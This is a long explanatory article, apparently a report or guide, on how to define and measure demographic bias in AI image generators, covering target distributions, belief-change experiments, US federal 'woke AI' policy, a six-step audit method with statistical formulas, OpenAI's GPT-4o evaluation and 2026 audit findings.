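OpenAI says it eventually wants to localise pictures to the user's surroundings. Developers who try this would need to take demographic shares from statistics rather than from the local web. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, searched Google Images for "person" from 52 countries, in each country's main language. About 90% of the results in Hungary and Turkey showed men, compared with about half in Iceland and Finland. The share of men tended to be higher in countries with more gender inequality. The user's location is also a poor guide to the audience, since a charity in Oslo may need a picture for a clinic in Ghana.

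A developer that aims only for variety doesn't have to defend any particular percentage. For GPT-4o, OpenAI denied that its data established a single "correct" balance, and wanted the model to reflect a relevant range of people instead of always drawing the most common group. One of its measures is the share of prompts that produce more than one gender, or more than one race, across 20 attempts. Aiming for variety rules out the worst result, in which a group that exists never appears.

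A test that requires only some variety among the images for each prompt is easy to pass, because one male nurse in 20 is enough. In OpenAI's test, 85% of the prompts for individuals produced more than one race, although 67% of the people drawn were white. An accurate model can also fail. If 87.3% of a model's nurses are women, all 20 will be women about 7% of the time.

The remaining option is to ask the user, who knows what the picture is for. Someone designing a poster to recruit men into nursing needs different pictures of nurses from someone illustrating a history of Victorian hospitals. OpenAI points to its personalisation settings and to the option of naming attributes in the prompt, but both rely on users to notice the choice. A product that asked outright would solve that problem. It would also have to ask about age, skin tone, build and much else, and few people want to fill in a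 form before they see an image. The model still needs a default for users who skip the questions, so the developer has to pick one of the other targets anyway.

### The same 100 nurses under each target

Suppose a model draws 100 pictures for "a photo of a nurse". They show 86 women and 14 men, and viewers would describe 70 of the nurses as white, 15 as Black, 11 as Asian and 4 as belonging to another group. A gap of up to 10 percentage points counts as a pass, since chance alone can produce gaps of nearly that size in 100 pictures.

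| Target | Women | Race or ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Fail: 86% against 50% | Fail: 70% white against 25% |
| US registered nurses | Pass: 86% against 87.3% | Pass: no gap above about one point |
| UK register | Pass: 86% against 87.6% | Pass for the UK as a whole (30% minority against 33.8%) and England (36%), fail for Wales (15.3%) and Scotland (9.1%) |
| A country where most nurses are men | Fail: 86% against less than 50% | Depends on the country |
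| Variety | Pass: both appear | Pass: several groups appear |
| The user's choice | Depends on the answer | Depends on the answer |

A critic and a defender of this model could both publish accurate numbers. A model that drew 100 women would be easier to judge because it would miss the US figure by 12.7 points, the UK figure by 12.4 and the worldwide figure by 15, and would also fail on equal shares and variety. An auditor who reports results against several targets can show which findings, like this one, hold under every plausible target and which depend on the target chosen.

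Such comparisons need counts. In *GLEaN*, Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026) produced a composite portrait for each of 40 prompts by aligning many faces drawn by Stable Diffusion XL and taking the median value of each pixel. Only six of the 40 portraits look like women, and the nurse is one of them. But the composite nurse would probably look female whether 70% or 100% of the underlying nurses were women, so an auditor can use it to identify the majority group but not to check a percentage.

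### Prompts that already have an answer

None of these targets suits "the Founding Fathers". The prompt refers to particular people, so even a single picture that changes their race or sex is wrong. Male nurses exist, so a single picture of one can't be wrong in this way, though a large set of pictures can contain too many or too few of them.

OpenAI separately tests prompts that imply particular attributes. Its two examples are the Founding Fathers and "A stereotypical Indian person". The score is the share of pictures whose attributes match the expected ones, so any variety counts as an error. DALL·E 3 scored 92% and GPT-4o 97%. The Indian example suits this test less well. The prompt fixes the nationality, but India is a varied country and there is no fact about what its stereotypical citizen looks like.

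Many prompts fall in between. *Rendering misrepresentation* (Baum and Villasenor, 2024), the Brookings article that tested DALL·E 3's prompt rewriting, gives "a street scene in Reykjavik" and "a street scene in Tokyo" as examples. A realistic set of pictures for either prompt has to reflect who lives in that city, which still leaves room for some variety. The more precisely a prompt specifies a place and time, the stronger the case for matching real statistics. Someone who writes "registered nurses at a US hospital in 2025" is close to asking for the Bureau of Labor Statistics' numbers, unlike someone who just writes "a nurse".

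If the user names the attribute, nobody has to choose a distribution for it, and "a male nurse" should produce a man every time. That prompt is an anti-stereotype request because it names an attribute that contradicts a known stereotype, while "a female nurse" is a stereotype request. A model that follows the stereotype request more reliably than the anti-stereotype request is biased, whatever mix someone prefers for plain "nurse". OpenAI expects its model to follow stated attributes even when the result is historically inaccurate. An auditor can thus sort prompts by whether the user stated the attribute and, if not, whether the facts determine it. The choice of target only matters when neither is true.

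### Whether skewed pictures change what people believe

Much of the case for wider representation depends on pictures influencing the people who see them. The clearest evidence comes from experiments with search results. Vlasceanu and Amodio showed 130 Americans sets of pictures that looked like Google results for four obscure occupations: chandler, draper, peruker (a wig-maker) and lapidary. In some sets 90% of the people were men, and in others half were. Each participant saw both kinds of set, with the occupations assigned at random.

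Before seeing any pictures, participants mostly guessed that a person in one of these trades would be a man. After seeing the balanced sets, they named a woman as more likely in 58% of their answers, compared with 31% after the male-dominated sets. When they then chose between a male and a female job applicant, they were about 24 percentage points more likely to pick the woman if the pictures for that occupation had been balanced.

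Nearly all of the change came from the balanced pictures, since the male-dominated ones barely changed participants' guesses. In a second experiment with 137 people, male-dominated sets did shift beliefs towards men (coefficient 0.11), and sets with 70% women shifted them about three times as far towards women (0.32).

The researchers chose unfamiliar trades so that participants would start with few beliefs about them, and they measured the effect immediately. Most people know much more about nurses than about perukers, so pictures of nurses would probably change their beliefs less. But people see pictures of nurses repeatedly, and a single session can't measure the cumulative effect.

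In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) collected the top 100 Google pictures for each of 3,495 social categories, such as "nurse" and "banker", and paid people to label the gender of the faces. They compared the pictures with official US figures for 685 occupations. Men averaged about 54% in the official figures and 57.5% in the pictures.

They then recruited a nationally representative sample of 450 Americans, of whom 423 finished the task. One group googled pictures of 22 occupations in science, technology and the arts, another looked for descriptions of them in Google News, and a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each search, participants rated which gender they associated with an occupation. Searching for pictures left people with stronger gender associations than searching for text did.

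This experiment compared pictures with text rather than skewed pictures with balanced ones, so it can't show how much a better mix of pictures would help. Its main outcome also measured the strength of an association regardless of direction, so a participant who firmly linked nursing with women would score as more biased, even though most nurses are women.

Both experiments are often useful to people who argue for equal shares, but they support showing the real proportions at least as well. If pictures teach viewers who does a job, pictures in which half the nurses are men would mislead them about nursing today, though they might also encourage more men to apply. We can't tell from the evidence which effect matters more.

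Generated pictures may affect viewers differently from search results, because a search page shows dozens of people at once and seems to show what exists, whereas a generator may produce one picture that the viewer knows is invented. Ding and colleagues ran an experiment with generated faces on 291 people representative of the US population, who saw either the composite portraits or a data table with the same findings. Participants' trust in AI outputs fell moderately ($d_z = -0.59$), and they became less likely to believe that AI treats groups equally. The portraits worked as well as the table and took 32% less time to view. That makes them useful for explaining an audit to the public, but the experiment measured attitudes to AI, so it leaves open whether seeing a hundred generated nurses changes what someone thinks about nurses.

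### The dispute over accuracy and diversity

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which the Federal Register published as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). He told an AI summit that day that Americans do not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025). The order's leading example is a model that drew Vikings, the Founding Fathers and the Pope with the wrong race or sex, which the order attributes to training that put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of accuracy. According to the order, another model refused to make pictures celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other groups. The order names no products, but TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* connects it with pictures that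 Google's Gemini and Meta's Imagine produced in 2024.

The altered popes are hard to defend under any of the five targets, and so is refusing to draw one racial group while drawing others. Baum and Villasenor want generated pictures to be more diverse, but they also count the ahistorical ones as missteps.

The main disagreement is about open prompts. The order's definition of DEI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". Read broadly, this covers any deliberate change to a model's defaults, such as a developer's decision to show half of all doctors as women. A serious argument for the order's position is that by quietly altering the mix, a company replaces the user's request with its own view of how society should look, and users can't object to an instruction they can't see.

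The opposing argument starts from what models draw when developers don't adjust the mix of people. Baum and Villasenor had DALL·E 3 draw "a successful person" 20 times, and all 20 pictures showed a young white man. The rewritten prompts specified details such as a tailored suit and a city office, but never ethnicity, gender or age. Baum and Villasenor think such a set of pictures should include a wide range of people. The default is hard to call accurate, since plenty of successful people are women, or old, or not white. It isn't obviously neutral either, because it follows from the developer's choice of training data.

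Accuracy and diversity often require the same change. If a model draws every doctor as a white man, it would need to draw more women and more people of other races whether the target was the actual workforce or equal shares of each group. The two targets conflict for nurses, because equal shares would mean drawing men about four times as often as they appear among US nurses.

The order's binding rules are narrower than its examples. They apply to federal purchases of large language models, which the order defines by their ability to produce text. The first rule, "truth-seeking", covers prompts that ask for factual information or analysis, which "a photo of a nurse" probably doesn't. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids developers from intentionally building in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user prompts for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet this requirement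 by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, so a developer that has chosen a target for nurses could presumably keep it if it published the target.

The White House budget office extended the policy to pictures that December. Under OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), agencies that buy image tools must, "where practicable", use the guidance to decide what documentation to request, which can include system prompts and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. The memo sets no target mix. It repeats the neutrality rule without the order's phrase "such as DEI" and uses the word "woke" only when giving the order's title, as Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) points out. David Sacks, the White House's AI czar at the time, had said that the order was mainly aimed at DEI. The memo expires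 in December 2027 unless the office extends it. Hickok (2026), writing for Lawfare, objected that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves. This is a particular weakness for image tools, because a vendor that tests its own product can also pick the target that makes it look best.

The General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the federal government, has since softened its own version. Its draft contract clause of June 2026 required contractors to make their systems comply with the order's principles, according to the law firm Jenner & Block. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgements. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively.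 The government can still test for bias and for "unsolicited ideological content", and contractors have seven days to report any change that materially increases bias.

The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. It covers products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. That could include a chatbot that draws pictures. To test whether such a chatbot's pictures of nurses are biased, an agency would first have to decide how many of the nurses should be men.

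## How to measure bias in a model's images

An audit of an image generator has six steps. The auditor writes prompts, fixes the model version and settings, generates many pictures for each prompt, labels the people in them, compares the labels with a target, and reports the uncertainty. A careless choice at any step can hide a bias or make the model appear to have one it doesn't have.

### Step 1: Write the prompts

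Most audits use a template such as "a photo of a [occupation]", which leaves gender, race and age unspecified. The wording can greatly affect the results. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* tested OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 with four phrases that most people would treat as interchangeable, generating 400 pictures for each. Face-analysis software classified 99.2% of the people as men for "a human being", 92.0% for "an individual", 63.7% for "a person" and only 27.5% for "someone". An auditor who tried just one of these phrases could have reported either a male or a female default, depending on the phrase. Auditors can avoid this problem by using several phrasings and publishing the result for each.

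A prompt meant to leave an attribute open can also hint at it. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote three prompts for each of the 1,831 scenes in *IMPLICIT-Bench*: a neutral one ("A person sprinting on a track field"), a stereotype request and an anti-stereotype request. They then showed each prompt on its own to four language models, which classified between 74% and 89% of the neutral prompts as neutral, so the rest may have contained a hint.

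Auditors who choose prompts because they produced biased pictures need to generate new pictures before measuring bias. Dai and colleagues started with 4,705 scenes and kept those in which the generator Qwen-Image leaned towards the stereotype. When they redrew 300 of the kept scenes, 61.2% still leaned that way, compared with 8.7% of the rejected ones. The selection therefore found real defaults, but also some scenes that had leaned towards the stereotype by chance. Because the scenes were selected for bias, bias rates on this benchmark are much higher than they would be for ordinary prompts.

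### Step 2: Fix the model version and settings

The settings to record include the model version, the date, the picture size, the guidance scale and the number of denoising steps. In *How I Met Your Bias* (2025), Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "A portrait photo of a lawyer" using 6 to 250 steps. The share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% and tended to rise with the number of steps, so the share of women varied almost fourfold within the same model. If two audits use different settings, a difference like this can look like a change in the model.

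Auditors should usually test a closed product with its default settings, since most users never change them. They should also record any prompts the product rewrites. Park and colleagues found that a language model asked to expand neutral prompts often added words such as "his", "woman" or "late 40s". Testing the image model directly would miss these additions, so the results wouldn't describe what users of the full product see.

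Each picture should use a different random seed, the number that determines the starting noise, because reusing a seed with the same prompt and settings can produce the same picture. Using the same list of seeds to test a model before and after a repair removes some of the random variation from the comparison.

### Step 3: Sample repeatedly

Suppose 14 of the 20 people in a set of generated pictures are men. The estimated share is 70%, but a model with a different true share could easily have produced the same set. A standard way to express this is the Wilson interval, where $\hat{p}$ is the observed share, $n$ is the number of pictures and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence:

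$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 14 men in 20, this runs from 48% to 85%. The model might draw men and women equally often, or nearly six men for every woman. (Roos and colleagues use the more cautious Clopper-Pearson method, which gives 46% to 88%.)

Small samples can also miss small groups. If a group makes up 10% of a model's images, the chance that it appears in none of 20 pictures is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%.

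| Pictures | 95% interval if 70% show men | Chance of missing a group with a 10% share | Chance of missing a group with a 1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 48% to 85% | 12% | 82% |
| 100 | 60% to 78% | under 0.01% | 37% |
| 400 | 65% to 74% | practically zero | 2% |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many pictures.

An auditor who only wants an average for the whole model can use more prompts and fewer pictures per prompt. *BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 47,040 prompts with eight pictures each, and reports that using one picture per prompt would have changed its scores by less than 1%. But eight pictures are too few to give a precise estimate for any one prompt. If six of the eight show men, the 95% confidence interval for the share of men runs from 41% to 93%.

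Some requests produce no picture. In Dai and colleagues' tests, Google's Nano Banana 2 returned nothing for 21.2% of the neutral requests, mostly those about race, religion and professions. An auditor who drops these cases without saying so is measuring only the prompts that produced a picture, so the results need to list refusals separately.

### Step 4: Label the images

Generated people have no gender or ethnicity of their own, as Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) point out in *Stable Bias*. A label can only record how a generated person looks to the human or software that assigns it.

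The categories also differ between audits. Luo and colleagues use two sexes, because they see no reliable way to recognise non-binary people from a picture. They leave out Hispanic people, whose appearance they consider too varied to identify without stereotypes. OpenAI counts "Latino" as a race, unlike the US employment statistics, so its shares can't be compared directly with those figures.

Software does most of the labelling, and its accuracy varies widely. Luo and colleagues had ten people label 1,000 generated pictures and compared the labels from several models with theirs. CLIP matched the human labels 87.2% of the time for sex, 71.4% for race and only 37.9% for age. The best general-purpose model, InternVL, matched 100% of the labels for sex but 74.3% for race. After further training on about 195,000 labelled photographs of faces, it reached 98.6% for race and 95.2% for age.

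Random labelling errors tend to make a very skewed model look fairer. Suppose a model draws 10 women in every 100 people, and the software is right 87.2% of the time for both sexes. It will recognise about 9 of the women and mistake about 12 of the 90 men for women, so the audit will report roughly 20% women, twice the true share. If the accuracy $a$ really is the same for both sexes, an auditor can recover the true share $p$ from the measured share $m$:

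$$p = \frac{m - (1 - a)}{2a - 1}$$

Errors that follow stereotypes instead exaggerate the skew, as when the software labels every masked surgeon as a man. This is a particular risk with vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, because they were often trained on the same kind of web data as the generator. Roos and colleagues labelled gender with a version of LLaVA, the model that generated a false account of a Black runner's childhood as poor.

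Filtering can introduce a similar error. Roos and colleagues kept only pictures with a single, clearly visible face. If a model tends to draw male welders behind masks and female welders with their visors up, this filter would remove more of the men. The auditor should report how many pictures the filter removed and look through a sample of them.

A second labeller from a different company can reveal some of these problems. Dai and colleagues had Qwen3-VL and GPT-5.4 label the same pictures from neutral prompts. Qwen3-VL labelled 52.5% of them as showing the stereotype and GPT-5.4 only 37.0%, because GPT-5.4 chose "neither" more often. The two gave opposite labels to just 0.8% of the pictures. Among the pictures that each model labelled with one of the two attributes, the stereotype accounted for about 91% under both. An audit should therefore give the share of unclear labels and say whether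 its percentages include them.

Park and colleagues found 82% and 91% agreement when they checked their labels with two other models. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025), which audits how generated objects change when the prompt mentions a demographic group, compared bias scores from three vision-language models and found correlations of 0.86 to 0.90. These checks show that the results don't depend on one model's quirks, but they can't detect a mistake that all the models share. People should therefore label a random sample as well, though their labels won't be perfectly consistent either. In Dai and colleagues' study, different raters' scores for how stereotypical a picture was correlated at only 0.65.

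#### Skin tone and lighting

Measuring skin tone from pixels avoids racial categories, but a pixel's colour depends on the light as well as the skin. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* cites experiments in which lighting, cameras and backgrounds moved a person's apparent tone by more than one step on the ten-step Monk scale. Generated portraits often have warm, cinematic lighting, which makes skin measure darker than it would in neutral light. An audit that uses raw pixels can therefore understate how often a model draws light-skinned people.

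The study estimated the colour of the light from the brightest background pixels and corrected the whole picture for it. It then masked out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips, sorted the remaining skin pixels into four groups by colour, averaged the largest groups, and found the reference tone closest to the result.

Even so, women's skin measured darker than men's. This may be because the models often gave women blush and warm make-up on the cheeks, which the mask does not exclude. Anyone who read only the numbers, without looking at the pictures, might conclude that the models associate women with darker skin.

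#### Attributes that a picture can't show

Some attributes are hard to see in an image. Dai and colleagues tested this by requesting each attribute explicitly and checking whether the judges could recognise it. For socioeconomic status, disability, sexual orientation and nationality, requests for both sides of the stereotype succeeded in at most 12% of cases. A low bias score for one of these attributes may only mean that the labeller couldn't see it.

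### Step 5: Compare the labels with the target

The simplest measure is the share of each class. If $n_k$ of the labelled people belong to class $k$, and there are $K$ classes,

$$p_k = \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} n_j}$$

Shares are easy to read, and an auditor should always publish them. The other common measures reduce the shares to a single number, which makes comparisons easier but loses information.

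Normalised Shannon entropy measures how evenly people are spread over the classes:

$$H = -\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k}{\log K}$$

Gender entropy is 0 if everyone belongs to one class and 1 if all classes are equally common. A class with no people contributes zero. The 100 nurses from the earlier example, 86 women and 14 men, have a gender entropy of 0.58. A group of 86 men and 14 women would have the same value, because entropy doesn't depend on which class is larger.

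OpenAI's "frequency of heterogeneous outputs" is the variety measure mentioned earlier, the share of prompts that produce more than one class. It depends heavily on the sample size. A prompt that produces women 5% of the time will count as mixed in 64% of 20-picture samples and over 99% of 100-picture samples. Figures from two audits are therefore comparable only if both used the same number of pictures per prompt.

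Total variation distance compares the shares with a target $q$:

$$D = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lvert p_k - q_k \rvert$$

This is the fraction of people who would have to belong to a different class for the pictures to match the target. Setting every $q_k$ to $1/K$ gives the distance from a uniform distribution. For the nurses, that distance is 0.36, but it is only 0.013 when the target is the makeup of US registered nurses, 87.3% of whom are women.

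Entropy and distance from uniform both implicitly treat equal shares as the ideal. The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) criticizes automated audits for often defining fairness as equal shares without justifying that target. An auditor whose target is the real workforce should instead measure distance from the workforce's shares. Most nurses are women, so a model that matched the workforce perfectly would score badly on entropy for nurses.

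Some scores also make large gaps look small. Luo and colleagues use the cosine similarity between the generated shares and the target, rescaled as

$$S = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{p \cdot q}{\lVert p \rVert \, \lVert q \rVert} + 1\right)$$

Because shares are never negative, $S$ can't fall below 0.5. A model that draws only men scores 0.85 against a target of half men and half women. The eight generators in the main comparison scored between 82 and 89 out of 100, so their results are much worse than they sound.

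### Step 6: Report the uncertainty

An interval like the one in step 3 is enough for a single prompt but can be far too narrow for a figure that covers several. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* used four phrases to generate 1,600 pictures with GPT Image 1.5, and 70.6% of them showed men. If we treat the pictures as independent observations, the 95% interval is 68% to 73%, yet the share of men for each of the four phrases falls outside it. Many pictures from a few prompts give a precise estimate for those prompts but very little information about other wordings.

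The usual solution is to resample whole prompts. If an audit has 100 prompts, a program draws 100 of them at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result. It does this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *DefaultShift* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares slow image generators with faster replacements by labelling the colours they give to 48 kinds of object. It resamples the objects in the same way, so that extra pictures of cars don't count as evidence about cups.

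Comparing two sets of pictures is also difficult because random variation makes them differ even when the models are identical. If a model draws men and women equally often, the share of women in two batches of 20 pictures will differ by about 13 percentage points on average. The problem gets worse with more classes. In Yin and colleagues' simulations with 64 samples per side, the total variation distance between two identical models averaged about 0.2, so a repair that did nothing would seem to have changed about a fifth of the pictures.

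Yin and colleagues estimate this noise by repeatedly drawing pairs of samples from the original model's labels and measuring how far apart they are. Subtracting the average distance removes nearly all of the false difference, which makes the corrected score good for ranking models. But the score isn't reliable for deciding whether a particular change is real. In the simulations, a test based on it found a difference between identical models 56% of the time.

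They use cross-fitting for that decision. They split the pictures into halves, use one half to see which classes became more or less common, and measure the size of those changes in the other half. Then they swap the halves and average the two results. False alarms fell to 5.2%. In the simulation, the method detected 75% of the real differences with 32 samples and 92% with 64.

They also found that entropy can miss large changes. In 67 of 1,152 comparisons, it changed by no more than 0.05 even though at least 30% of the pictures had shifted to other colours. Similarly, a repair that took a model's images from 80% men to 80% women would leave entropy the same. Publishing each group's share before and after the repair would show the change.

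### OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-4o

In March 2025, OpenAI published a comparison of GPT-4o's image generation with DALL·E 3. The prompts asked for individuals, such as "a happy person" or "a doctor", or for groups, such as three construction workers. OpenAI sampled each prompt 20 times and labelled the results automatically. These are the figures for individuals:

| Measure | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
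| Men | 86% | 79% |
| Gender entropy | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Prompts with both genders | 35% | 46% |
| White people | 90% | 67% |
| Race entropy | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Prompts with more than one race | 52% | 85% |
| People with light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Skin-tone entropy | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Prompts with more than one skin tone | 61% | 96% |

GPT-4o did better on every measure, but the gain for gender was small. OpenAI appears to have calculated entropy for each prompt and then averaged, which would explain why the reported value is 0.27 when a split of 79% to 21% has an entropy of about 0.74. If 79 of 100 prompts always produced a man and the other 21 always produced a woman, the overall split would be the same but the average entropy would be zero.

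GPT-4o was closer to this extreme than the overall split suggests. For 54% of the prompts, all 20 pictures showed the same gender. If the average entropy covers every prompt, the remaining prompts averaged about 0.59, which corresponds to roughly 17 people of one gender and three of the other. A user who asked for "a doctor" several times would probably have seen the same gender nearly every time.

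Race depended less on the prompt than gender did. The overall racial shares give an entropy of about 0.53 across OpenAI's seven groups, compared with a reported average of 0.36 within prompts, so the racial mix for a typical prompt was closer to the overall mix than the gender mix was.

Measuring how often a model's outputs vary can miss skin tones that the model almost never depicts. GPT-4o produced more than one skin tone for 96% of prompts, but the share of people in the "very dark" category rounded to 0% for both models.

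For groups, GPT-4o's people were 56% men, the gender entropy was 0.95, and every prompt produced both genders. A group picture contains several people, so a mixed result is easier to get. (DALL·E 3's published gender shares for groups, 61% and 35%, add up to only 96%, although a footnote says that OpenAI scaled all the numbers to total 100%.)

OpenAI didn't commit to any particular balance, but it named entropy and the frequency of heterogeneous outputs as its key measures of progress on gender. In practice, raising entropy means moving towards equal shares. The bias results also lack error margins and the number of prompts, so a reader can't work out how much of the drop from 86% to 79% might be due to chance.

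A developer could raise all of these scores by adding random ethnicities and genders to every prompt. The historical-accuracy test described earlier would detect this, and GPT-4o's higher score on it (97% against 92%) suggests that the extra variety for open prompts did not extend to prompts such as "The founding fathers". OpenAI considers the test saturated, meaning it can no longer show much improvement, though it could still reveal a decline.

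OpenAI has not repeated the evaluation in its system cards for newer image models. Neither the April card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 nor the September 2026 card for Images 2.5 has figures on gender, race or skin tone. The September card includes significance tests for its safety results, so readers can tell whether the new models produce fewer prohibited images, but not whether they still depict men 79% of the time. Outsiders can run a similar test, but they can't reproduce the original because the 2025 document gives only a few example prompts.

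### Audits without fixed identity labels

*Stable Bias* measures bias without assigning a gender or race to each generated person. Luccioni and colleagues first generated portraits from prompts that named a gender and an ethnicity. They converted the pictures into lists of numbers and used software to group similar ones into 12, 24 or 48 clusters. Many clusters matched a combination such as Latina women, and some separated people further by hair or skin tone. The researchers then generated pictures for different professions and checked which clusters these resembled. If the pictures for a profession fall mostly into clusters of white men, the model's default for that profession is skewed.

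The method handles gender and ethnicity together, which suits questions about groups such as Black women. It still depends on a list of identities, since someone has to write the first set of prompts. It also inherits the generator's stereotypes. If a model draws every "Native American" person in a feather headdress, a Native American accountant in a suit will end up in some other cluster. The choice of software also matters, since embeddings from a question-answering model separated the identity groups better than CLIP's did.

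Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, also work without a list of identities and measure bias of any kind, including marketing bias. They tested their measures on four models and on altered versions that they had deliberately biased. Testing on deliberately biased models is a useful check for any audit method, because a measure that doesn't respond to a planted bias can't be trusted to find a natural one.

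### Searching for biases that nobody listed

An audit that uses a fixed list of attributes can find only the biases on that list. *TIBET* (Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a language model to suggest what might be skewed for each prompt, such as gender, physical appearance or disability. The language model then writes variants of the prompt that specify the different possibilities. The image generator produces 48 images for the original prompt and 48 for each variant, and a vision-language model answers questions about all of them.

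The program counts the words in the answers. If a word appears $w_i$ times for the original prompt and $w'_i$ times for a variant, the Concept Association Score is the overlap between the two sets of counts:

$$\text{CAS} = \frac{\sum_i \min(w_i, w'_i)}{\sum_i \max(w_i, w'_i)}$$

A score of 1 means the answers match completely. The measure of bias is the average distance of the variants' scores from their mean, divided by the largest value that average could take. Suppose the pictures for "a computer programmer" score 0.8 against the male variant and 0.4 against the female one. The mean is 0.6, each score is 0.2 away from it, and the largest possible average distance for two variants is 0.5, so the bias is 0.4.

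That number doesn't measure the share of men, and it can't show whether a model matches a workforce target. The method's advantage is that its word counts also reveal odd defaults, such as programmers who always wear glasses. Its weak points are the two helper models, because the language model may fail to suggest a bias and the vision-language model may answer according to its own stereotypes.

OpenBias, by D'Incà and colleagues, follows a similar plan. According to Ding and colleagues, it uses a language model to propose biases, a generator to draw the pictures, and a question-answering model to measure the results. It discards proposals about details that the caption already specifies. *MineTheGap* (2025), which presents a rival method, reports that for the prompt "A hedgehog nestled in a handwoven rattan basket", OpenBias proposed the type of animal and the material of the basket, then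 discarded both because they were in the caption. The rival method had marked the pictures as biased in other ways.

Another competitor, *AutoDebias* (2025), reports that OpenBias detected known biases with 31.1% accuracy, compared with 91.6% for its own method. The test favoured the newer method because it included details, such as spiky hair and sleeve tattoos, that OpenBias was not designed to find. Still, if such a search finds nothing, that is weak evidence that a model is unbiased. The biases a search suggests are more useful as a list of attributes to test, with new pictures and labels that a person has checked.

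## What audits have found

Early audits of image generators, in 2022 and 2023, mostly tested Stable Diffusion and DALL-E. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) found stereotyped pictures for ordinary prompts that mentioned only a trait, an occupation or an object. Some pictures kept the stereotype even when the user asked for its opposite. *Demographic Stereotypes* (2023), Stanford HAI's summary of the study, adds that DALL-E also had substantial biases, often less obvious ones, despite OpenAI's guardrails. Luccioni and colleagues found that DALL-E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion all under-represented marginalised groups, to different degrees.

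Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023) analysed more than 5,000 Stable Diffusion images. They included 300 faces for each of 14 occupations, half of them well paid and half poorly paid, according to *Stable Biases*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Women were scarce in the prestigious jobs, and people with darker skin were over-represented in the low-paid ones. Of the generated fast-food workers, 70% had darker skin, although about 70% of real US fast-food workers are white. The comparison is rough because skin tone isn't race. In the Midjourney images described in The Conversation, older people appeared only for specialised job titles such as "news analyst", and all of them were men.

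Few people still use those models. Audits from 2026 cover much newer ones, and they test scenes, actions and stories as well as portraits.

### Opposite defaults for "a person"

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (February 2026) compares GPT Image 1.5 with Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image (also called Nano Banana). The study prompted both models with the four phrases discussed earlier, from "a human being" to "someone", and used face-analysis software to label the 3,200 pictures.

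| | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 93.7% | 29.4% |
| Women, lowest and highest phrase | 86.5% and 99.5% | 0.8% and 72.5% |
| Labelled white | 95.9% | 96.9% |
| Labelled Black | 0 of 1,600 | 38 of 1,600 |
| Labelled Asian | 0 of 1,600 | 6 of 1,600 |
| Average apparent age | 26.5 | 31.7 |

The two models default to opposite genders, but both drew people whom the software labelled white more than 95% of the time. If the labels are right, Gemini almost certainly draws Black people less than 0.2% of the time for these phrases.

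The combined figure of 96.4% white refers to race labels, not skin tone, which the study measured separately. One of its measures was the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skin into six types from palest (I) to darkest (VI). For the prompt "a person", 71% of the people Gemini drew fell into the middle types, III and IV, compared with under 6% of GPT's. Many of the people labelled white in Gemini's pictures therefore had medium skin by this measure. The labelling software may apply "white" broadly, or the women's make-up may have darkened the readings. GPT drew nobody in the two darkest types.

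Four prompts are enough to show that neither model draws a varied population when asked for a person with no other details. The race result is especially reliable because it held for every prompt. The gender result for GPT is much less general because it changed so much from prompt to prompt. Prompts without an occupation, place or activity also can't show whether Gemini would draw a woman when asked for a mechanic, or whether either model would follow a request for a Black woman. The pictures came from the companies' programming interfaces, so people who use an app that rewrites prompts may see different results.

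The paper suggests that Gemini's female skew may be Google's over-correction for the male skew in older data. That is possible, but the generated images alone can't confirm it.

### Asking for the opposite of the stereotype

IMPLICIT-Bench, which Dai and colleagues published in September 2026, compares what a model draws by default with what it draws for the same scene when asked for a stereotype or its opposite. The stereotypes come from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two collections of human-written sentence pairs for testing language models. One pair describes a man who "was very fast and athletic", named Jerome in one sentence to suggest that he is Black and Tom in the other to suggest that he is white. A language model turned each pair into an entry with a subject, a stereotypical attribute and its opposite, then used the entry to write the benchmark's three prompts. The pair about Jerome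 and Tom produced the sprinter prompt quoted earlier, along with a stereotype request for a Black sprinter and an anti-stereotype request for a white one.

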